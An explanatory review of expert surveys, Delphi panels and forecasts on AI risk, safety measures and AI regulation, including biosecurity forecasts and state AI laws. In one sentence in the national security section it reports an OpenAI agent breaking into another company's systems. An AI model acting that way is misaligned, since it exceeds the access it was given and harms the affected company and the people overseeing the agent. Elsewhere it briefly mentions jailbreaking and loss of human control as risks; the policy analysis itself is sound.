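A panel chosen more broadly might have different priorities. In mid-2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. When asked for their single biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named problems of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers.

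Each person was asked for a single worry, so the 3% does not measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously. In the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone could give that answer and still worry more about misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters with special access to the truth, and for its framing around extinction. Their own question avoids forecasts but records only each person's greatest worry. Most people invited to each survey did not respond, so neither result is a reliable estimate for the whole field.

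Experts who worry less about extinction may still support safety measures. A researcher who worries about malicious use, for example, has good reason to want companies to monitor how people use their models. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, only 38% of respondents were AI safety specialists, yet outside audits, incident reporting and risk assessments before release had strong support across the different groups of experts. Choosing safety-minded respondents may therefore affect support for drastic measures, such as pausing development, more than support for audits.

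### Is familiarity a bias or a qualification?

A defender of these panels can reply that familiarity with AI safety is relevant knowledge. If specialists worry more because they have studied the arguments, adding people who haven't heard them would make the panel less accurate. Familiarity also helps people understand the questions. In the 2023 survey, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a general approach to managing an organisation's risks. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many did not know the term.

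The reply is a strong one, but Field's correlation cannot show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. People who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject or apply for a safety fellowship. People who study the arguments and find them weak may move on to other work and never appear on a list of AI safety experts. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so choosing people for their knowledge of safety concepts could exclude some who know more about how current systems work.

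The value of this knowledge also depends on what the panel has to rate. Knowing about instrumental convergence may help someone judge how dangerous an advanced AI system could be, but it helps less in judging whether an inspectorate can find enough qualified staff or whether companies will evade a rule. People who have run safety systems in aviation or nuclear power may know more about those questions, and Schuett and colleagues suggested including them in future surveys. A panel's expertise and the questions it is asked can greatly change the conclusion. Experts on a RAND panel, for example, doubted that strict AI rules could succeed.

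An organiser can partly separate knowledge from concern by measuring both. Before rating any measures, experts could say how worried they are about AI and answer factual questions about audits, incident reporting and regulation. If worried and unworried experts with similar knowledge give outside audits similar ratings, the panel's level of concern probably has little effect on that result. If their ratings differ widely, the organiser should publish each group's ratings separately, because a single average would depend on how many worried people were invited.

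## Why do other panels doubt that strict AI rules can succeed?

In early 2025, RAND asked a panel of American experts about ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, and mandatory audits ranked among the least promising. A year earlier, most respondents to the survey by Uuk and colleagues had agreed that outside audits would reduce serious AI risks. The two panels may not disagree, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law already required each measure, while RAND's experts had to consider whether a measure was feasible. European policy experts, AI researchers and American security officials have also supported some controls on AI while doubting that governments could adopt them or make them work. Illinois has since passed a law that requires audits starting in 2028.

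### What RAND's panel thought

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. The catastrophes in question included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make bioweapons and the loss of human control over AI. The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds during January and February 2025.

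The panel was lukewarm about most categories. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. For example, a company might pay outsiders who report flaws in its models, or a state might protect researchers from lawsuits when they test models in good faith. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on promising measures that don't depend on it.

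By the end of the study, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned from one another or followed the majority, as can happen in any Delphi study. They may also have responded to the news. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Regardless of what the rest of the panel said, an expert had good reason to think new federal rules were less likely in February than at the start of January.

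Dropout is another possible cause. RAND counts 24 participants, but ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a third-party summary of the study, counts 16. Both numbers could be right if 24 experts started and 16 finished. Suppose the 24 rated a category's feasibility at 3.0 out of 5 on average, and the eight who later left had averaged 3.6. The other 16 would have averaged 2.7, so the panel would seem to have lost confidence even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing the first and last answers of the 16 who finished would avoid this error.

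The two accounts also differ on desirability. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the experts rated nearly all the categories as desirable but doubted whether they were feasible. RAND, on its own page, describes the desirability of most categories as uncertain. RAND is the better authority on its own study, though an average slightly above the midpoint of a scale could fit both descriptions. The difference matters when using the results, because an expert who wants mandatory audits but expects Congress to block them might support a campaign for them, and an expert who doubts that audits are desirable would not.

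The panel may have worried about effectiveness as well as politics. If ThinkTankWeekly's figures are right, the experts expected the measures to work least well against malicious users, with an average effectiveness of 2.3, compared with 3.0 for users without malicious intent and 3.3 for AI developers.

### Four possible reasons for the gap

The two surveys differ in at least four ways that could explain why audits did so much better in one than in the other.

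| | Uuk and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 76 experts from several fields and countries | 24 experts based in the United States |
| Date | 2024 | January and February 2025 |
| Meaning of success | The measure reduces a risk, once adopted and enforced | The measure is desirable and feasible |
| Compulsion | The law requires every measure | Some measures are voluntary and others mandatory |
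| Result for audits | 62% to 87% agreed that they would be effective | Among the least promising categories |

Different meanings of success could explain the whole gap. An expert who expects well-run audits to work, but doubts that Congress will ever require them, could call them effective in the first survey and unfeasible in the second. The high ratings for technical feasibility that Uuk and colleagues report are also compatible with RAND's results, since a measure can be technically easy but politically hopeless. Even the doubts about desirability may come from the question, because an expert can think that audits work but still object to the delay, the expense or the power they would give a regulator.

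Compulsion is the only one of the four explanations that the published results can partly isolate. In a single study, one RAND panel put voluntary safety standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom, so differences between panels, dates or definitions can't explain the contrast. But a mandatory standard needs a government to adopt it, whereas companies could publish a voluntary one tomorrow, which makes the voluntary standard feasible almost by definition. An expert could rate it highly feasible without considering the harder question of whether companies would follow it when it cost them money.

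Compulsion also didn't obviously lower the ratings of audits in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, where every measure was compulsory. It may lower ratings mainly when experts have to think about how a rule would get through Congress.

The date probably matters for the same reason. A change of president could easily have lowered RAND's feasibility ratings, but it had less bearing on measures that respondents had to treat as already law. The effect of who was on each panel is harder to judge, because neither panel answered the other's question. An organiser could test this by asking one panel to rate mandatory audits twice, once assuming that a competent regulator already enforced them and once without any assumption. If the same experts gave high ratings with the assumption and low ratings without it, the difference in questions could explain the gap even if the two panels held similar views.

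### European experts wanted more than they expected

Ojanen and colleagues asked their European panel separately what it wanted and what it thought likely. In the first round, 86% wanted robust global AI governance by 2030, but only about a quarter thought it likely. Nearly half wanted severe safety restrictions on ever larger AI models within the next few years, but no more than 14% thought them likely. One expert said that even the EU, which is unusually open to regulation, had settled for "very basic safeguards" on the largest open-source models.

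The experts gave these answers before seeing any results, so feedback from the rest of the panel can't have caused their pessimism. Desirability bias is still possible, because the experts who most wanted global governance may have thought it more likely than their colleagues did.

The European panel seems to contradict RAND's on voluntary measures. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and one argued that competition between companies made self-regulation "wholly unsuitable". But RAND's experts were judging what could happen in a country with no comprehensive AI law, while the EU had just passed its AI Act. The European panel also had hardly any members from industry. The statement they rated was confusing, because it described conformity assessments as a form of self-regulation, although the AI Act makes them compulsory for high-risk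 systems.

Later events gave the panel's doubts some support. Ojanen and colleagues note that in 2025, as geopolitical competition grew, the European Commission proposed loosening its digital rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

### Worried researchers who disagree about red lines

People who think AI is very dangerous can still doubt that strict rules can succeed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which would do the same, until progress no longer needed people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the group was split over red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers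 or governments if an AI system crosses them.

These panels' objections were mostly practical. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a broad limit that is closer to the danger, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One researcher at a leading AI company thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Panelists also objected that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing.

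Almost all the researchers favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed limits, and someone can support both. But since the reports would be mandatory, these researchers seem to have objected less to compulsion than to fixing a limit in advance. A comparison of voluntary and mandatory standards, like RAND's, would not show that preference.

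Company researchers and academics disagreed about how likely the danger was. Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and that their employers encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics said their culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a person's reputation. The disagreement may also arise partly because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies that pursue it. People who expect major obstacles have less reason to want limits soon, so a panel's views on red lines could depend on where its members work.

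The interviews are more reliable evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept each one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to classify participants' positions on some questions from the transcripts. Field alone developed the categories for the rest of the analysis, and the team did not measure whether a second person would have coded the interviews the same way.

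### Security officials who trust testing but not the testers

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people much closer to government decisions. It invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations. Of the 111 who completed the survey, 87% had worked for the US government.

Respondents rated testing and evaluating models the most effective of several approaches to preventing an AI catastrophe, with 74% giving it 4 or 5 out of 5. The report also gives this figure as 79%, probably because one calculation leaves out people who were unsure. International coordination received the lowest rating.

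The panel had much less confidence in institutions. Asked about the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In written answers, some said that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on the companies that sold them. Some members therefore thought the government could not carry out the measure that the panel considered most effective. If the panel had rated effectiveness on the assumption that testing would be competent, the ratings would have hidden this problem.

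Some of the survey's other results are less decisive than they sound. The report's finding that 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard for AI risks in cybersecurity comes from an optional section that only 42 people answered. The figure also combines three answers to a question about the most effective approach. Of those who responded, 36% chose federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 31% chose separate standards for each sector, and 26% chose the strictest option, mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

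Similarly, the report describes the panel as leaning slightly towards caution when choosing between safety and the speed of AI development. On the panel, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed, a gap of about three people, while 38% wanted a balance.

The panel agreed much more strongly on narrow prohibitions. For example, 96% said that people, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule avoids the problem that troubled the AI researchers because it forbids a recognisable act rather than a capability that somebody has to measure. In July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions. Committee approval is only one step towards a law, but it suggests that strict rules may be more feasible when they are narrow.

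Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili points out that the survey closed on 15 July, just before reports that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Officials who answered a month later might have wanted stricter rules, had less confidence in institutions, or both.

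### Forecasts of AI rules

Most feasibility ratings have no deadline and don't define success, so nobody can tell later whether they were right. Forecasts should be easier to check. In spring 2023, the forecasting company Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop where about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts estimated the chances of specific policies. Five or six people answered a typical question. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the closest later events.

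| Forecast | Probability | Closest event by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| By 2027, both a ban on open-sourcing the most powerful language models and limits on AI models calling themselves through their own software interfaces | 5% | The US government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
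| A joint commitment by three of the largest AI labs, before 2027, to constrain development or deployment | 50% | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development |
| A US–China treaty by 2030 on mutual transparency about large training runs | 16% | The deadline has not passed |

The score for the first forecast, which gave a probability of 15%, depends on what "by 2026" means. If the government had to introduce a reporting requirement before 2026, the event happened within months. If the requirement had to be in force when 2026 began, Biden's order doesn't count. The Metaculus report's short description of the event doesn't settle which reading is right. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The forecast scores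 0.72 (0.85²) on the first reading and 0.02 (0.15²) on the second. Even a score of 0.72 would prove little, because about one in seven events with a forecast of 15% should happen.

The next two events in the table do not match their forecasts. The workshop's export control would have made it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model above a certain level, but the action in 2026 affected only two models from one company. The second forecast was about a commitment by employers, but the event was a letter from their employees.

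Metaculus also concluded that "meaningful" American policy action, defined as action that reduces existential risk by a non-trivial amount, was unlikely before 2027. Checking this conclusion would require evidence of how any new laws had affected that risk, as well as a list of the laws.

### What governments did next

American states have passed many AI laws while Congress has debated them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150, or roughly one in eight, became law. But the bills covered everything from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, so this rate is only a rough starting point for judging the chances of a strict rule on frontier AI.

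Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes the first two. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

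The Illinois law directly challenges RAND's low rating of mandatory audits, made only about a year and a half earlier. Any expert who thought that no American government would require audits was wrong, but the law doesn't contradict those who doubted only that Congress would. Romanosky and colleagues had expected progress to come from the states. The audits start in 2028, so nobody can yet say how well they will work.

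California's and New York's laws combine elements from both ends of RAND's ranking. They are compulsory, which the panel considered unpromising, but they mostly require disclosure, which it wanted to encourage. They are closest to what the AI researchers favoured. A panel that rates only voluntary disclosure and mandatory standards might miss mandatory disclosure, the combination that legislators find easiest to pass.

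The federal record is mixed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that Trump's executive orders on AI have prioritized removing barriers over adding restrictions, as RAND's panel would have expected. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes a much tougher approach in practice. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

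RAND's experts had put government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising measures, and this was a severe one. But it needed no new law, and experts who think of Congress when they judge feasibility may overlook what officials can do with existing powers. A questionnaire can prevent this by specifying whether a measure would be a statute, an executive order or a regulator's decision. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so it shows that the government could impose a restriction at short notice but doesn't show that it could keep one in place. The panel's main prediction was that comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Unless Congress acts sooner, the five-year forecast can't be judged until early 2030.

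## Can experts say how much an AI safety measure reduces risk?

An expert who calls an AI safety measure effective could mean that it would remove a tenth of the risk or nearly all of it. Some researchers have therefore asked experts for probabilities instead of asking whether they agree that a measure works. In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, experts' median forecast of the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. A government can weigh such figures against the cost of the safeguards, but nobody has been able to check them. Related forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Experts expected it to do well on a virology test much later than it did, and to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did.

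### Forecasting an epidemic that people cause

In its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They answered first without any special assumption, then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and then with safeguards added.

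| What the experts assumed | Median chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The first kind of safeguard would require AI companies to keep their frontier models closed, so that nobody else could download them, and to protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The second would be a law in major economies requiring companies that make custom DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

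The last two rows of the table are based on the same assumption about AI, so the difference between them is the best estimate of the safeguards' effect. By that estimate, the safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, and remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily subtract 0.4% from 1.5% instead of from 1.25%.

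A measure that cuts the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 deaths a year on average, a figure that a finance ministry can use.

The 68% is the drop in the median risk estimate, however, and the typical expert may have expected a different reduction. Suppose three experts think the safeguards would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 4% to 0.3%. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, but the experts expect reductions of 20%, 4% and 93%, with a median of 20%. An organiser can avoid the problem by calculating each expert's reduction and then taking the median of those reductions.

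The 0.4% also depends on several policies at once, and keeping the models closed may be the most demanding of them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that developers can make closed models very secure against misuse with existing tools, but that models anyone can download are hard to safeguard at all. A government that required better protection against jailbreaking but still let companies release models for download might get much less than the forecast reduction.

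*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the narrower risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, using a simple model based on past cases and expert judgment. It puts the annual chance at 0.1%. This would rise to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a further study of practical obstacles also gave significant results. The increase is of the same order as in the survey, but the model is not an independent check because it also relies partly on expert judgment.

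### Seeing a safeguard and imposing one

A forecast that depends on a stated condition is a conditional forecast. To estimate what a measure would do, the organiser compares

P(harm if the measure is absent) − P(harm if the measure is present)

Comparing an expert's risk estimates with and without a measure gives the measure's effect only if the expert imagines two worlds that are otherwise alike. But the presence of a measure is also evidence about the world, and experts may take it into account. Suppose there is a 20% chance that terrorists are trying to make a virus, and governments are more likely to require DNA screening if they are. An expert who learns that screening is required should then put that chance above 20%.

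| | Terrorists are trying | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments require screening | 80% | 20% |
| Annual risk without screening | 4% | 0.5% |
| Annual risk with screening | 2% | 0.25% |

Screening halves the risk whether or not terrorists are active, so a government that required it in both situations would cut the overall risk from 1.2% to 0.6%. Yet an expert who reasoned perfectly would forecast a risk of 1.1% if governments require screening and 0.7% if they don't. A screening law is evidence that terrorists are active, which raises the forecast by more than the screening lowers it. Forecasts can also overstate the benefit of screening. An expert may assume that a government competent enough to pass the law would also stockpile vaccines, and so attribute the benefit of the vaccines to screening.

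*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to choose policies, draws the same distinction between observing a condition and bringing it about. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* uses the example of NATO sending tanks to Ukraine. Forecasters might think a nuclear launch is more likely if NATO sends tanks because the tanks could lead to a clash that escalates, or because NATO might send them in response to a war that is already getting worse.

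The biological study avoided one version of this problem by holding AI's abilities fixed when it added the safeguards. Its forecasts about the virology test are harder to interpret. A test score does not itself cause epidemics, so experts must have treated it as a sign of what else AI could do, and they may have had different abilities in mind.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a similar comparison from the institute's survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid. The institute is cautious about this comparison, saying only that such questions "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress.

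An organiser can reduce the problem by specifying how the measure came about. Experts told "Suppose a court orders screening for reasons unrelated to any attack" have much less reason to imagine a more dangerous world than experts told "Suppose screening is law". Experts can also list their other assumptions, so the organiser can check whether they judged the same comparison.

### Too slow on the test, too hopeful about the laboratory

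Most experts in the biological study thought that AI would reach the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's model o3 and found that by April 2025 it matched a top group of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

That result should have affected the risk forecasts too. If an expert's overall forecast is 0.3%, and the forecast is 1.5% when AI passes the test and x when it doesn't, then

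0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x

where p is the chance that AI passes by the date in the question. Since x can't be below zero, p can't be more than 20%. When AI passed, an expert with these beliefs should have raised the overall forecast to somewhere near 1.5%.

Some months later, the institute asked a panel of 77 about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The panel was different, the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, and some members may not have heard about o3. Still, the answers suggest that experts may react less strongly to a real advance in AI than their conditional forecasts imply.

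The 77 people were forecasting a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus.

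| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the others could be partly chance.

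The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped, because only four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters' medians implied that AI would multiply it by 2.25, which is within that range. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at the first task, growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to expect far too many novices to succeed with AI.

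Safeguards become urgent sooner if AI gains knowledge sooner than experts expect, but they have less harm to prevent if that knowledge helps novices less than experts expect. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), warns that test scores alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of AI users to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030.

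### Twenty-four risks and one package of measures

The largest attempt to get probabilities for a wide range of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large damage to democracy or privacy.

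The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. Of the 24 risks, 18 had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first scenario. In the second, five did, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
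|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The fall from 18 risks to five sounds more dramatic than the changes in the probabilities because it counts only risks that crossed the 10% line. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points, one of the largest reductions, but it stayed above 10% and so did not affect the count. A fall from 10.5% to 9.5% would have. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in how they defined the levels of harm could have moved some risks across the line.

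The results can't show which measures would produce the reductions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists more than 2,200 measures, and one expert may have imagined voluntary testing while another imagined a treaty. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared details such as a budget would anchor the answers, and they accept that this made the answers noisier. The description also called the measures "cost-effective", so experts were meant to assume that they were worth their cost. Whether they are is one of the things a government would want to find out.

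A forecast of how much a package of measures reduces risk doesn't show which measures matter most, even if the package is precisely defined. If a package of audits, screening and incident reports cuts a risk from 20% to 12%, audits could account for all of the reduction or none of it. An organiser could ask experts to forecast the risk with each measure removed in turn, but two measures that stop the same attacks would both look worthless, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Also asking about each measure alone would reveal the overlap. Just ten measures have 1,024 possible combinations, so the organiser has to choose the most important combinations to ask about.

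The probabilities may also be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that compared slow and rapid progress, the median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave almost as high a chance to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. The gap may be partly due to definitions, since Saeri and colleagues included damage to democracy and privacy in theirs. They also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians.

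Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasts, and that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey, and others joined through a public form. The experts rated only the risks they knew well, which may have raised the figures further if experts specialise in what worries them.

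### Measures that could make things worse

Both studies describe safeguards in terms that suggest they help, but a real measure may backfire. For instance, a law that slows careful developers could help reckless ones, and publicity about a danger could give attackers ideas. Suppose experts think a measure has a 70% chance of cutting a risk by two percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by five. On average, it would raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2), yet every expert could truthfully agree that it would probably reduce the risk.

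For an older survey, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people with knowledge of the field, and 107 responded in October and November 2022. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, so they could object if they thought funding a goal would be harmful. On most scales of effectiveness, the lowest rating means only that a measure does nothing.

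The survey's answers are now mainly of historical interest because it closed around the time ChatGPT came out. Its respondents also came from a community focused on AI's long-term effects. A funder still needs to know whether experts think a proposal is useless or dangerous. A conditional forecast can show this too, as long as the organiser makes clear that experts may forecast an increase in risk.

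### How quickly do the estimates age?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that AI found to a Millennium Prize problem.

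Todd's comparison is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. Many of the misses also share a cause, the faster trend in AI progress since 2024, so they are closer to one large surprise than to many independent ones. Forecasts over a shorter period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports median forecasts for several tests at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

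Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. Test scores rose quickly while practical effects lagged, as in the laboratory trial. Updating a risk estimate in proportion to test scores could therefore be as misleading as leaving it unchanged.

Conditional forecasts should go out of date more slowly. For example, an estimate of the risk if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus doesn't depend on when AI reaches that point. But the estimated benefit of a safeguard can still go out of date if newer models are harder to protect or better at helping people evade screening.

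A panel can also repeat its forecasts, or AI models can make forecasts instead. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a regularly updated dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, along with preliminary forecasts for different policies. The models' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from human experts a few months earlier. The four models still disagreed despite frequent updates, with estimates ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

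### Outcomes that could test the experts soon

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI can make vague intuitions look rigorous, because there is no validated method for producing such estimates. The essay supports numerical forecasts in general, but its objection also applies to forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic, which has no past cases to count. Forecasts of smaller outcomes could at least show whether experts understand how safeguards work.

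| Outcome | What it would test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success in the laboratory with and without a model's safeguards | Whether safeguards withhold practical help | Attackers may be more skilled or persistent |
| Hours that hired testers need to jailbreak a model | How well the protection works | Depends on the testers' skill |
| Share of suspicious test orders that DNA companies refuse | How well screening works | Attackers may disguise their orders better |
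| First government restriction on a new model's release | Whether governments adopt safeguards | Does not measure any reduction in harm |
| Annual cybercrime losses | Whether total harm rises or falls | Has many causes besides AI |

The institute's panel has already forecast the last two. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028. The American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 did not count, because the models were already out. The median forecast for losses reported to the FBI in 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. We would learn little about a particular safeguard from either outcome.

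A version of the Active Site trial with safeguards switched on for some participants and off for others would reveal more. It would need tasks that a reasonable number of novices can complete with safeguards off, since safeguards can't do much to lower a success rate that is already near zero. It would also need more people. If safeguards cut the success rate from 20% to 10%, the organisers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

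Random assignment also solves a problem with scoring conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between forecasts for conditions that can and cannot be observed. If every DNA company starts screening on the same day, nobody will learn what would have happened that year without it. The government may also have acted because of the forecast. If randomly chosen companies start six months before the rest, researchers can send both groups the same test orders and score the experts' forecasts of what happens with and without screening.
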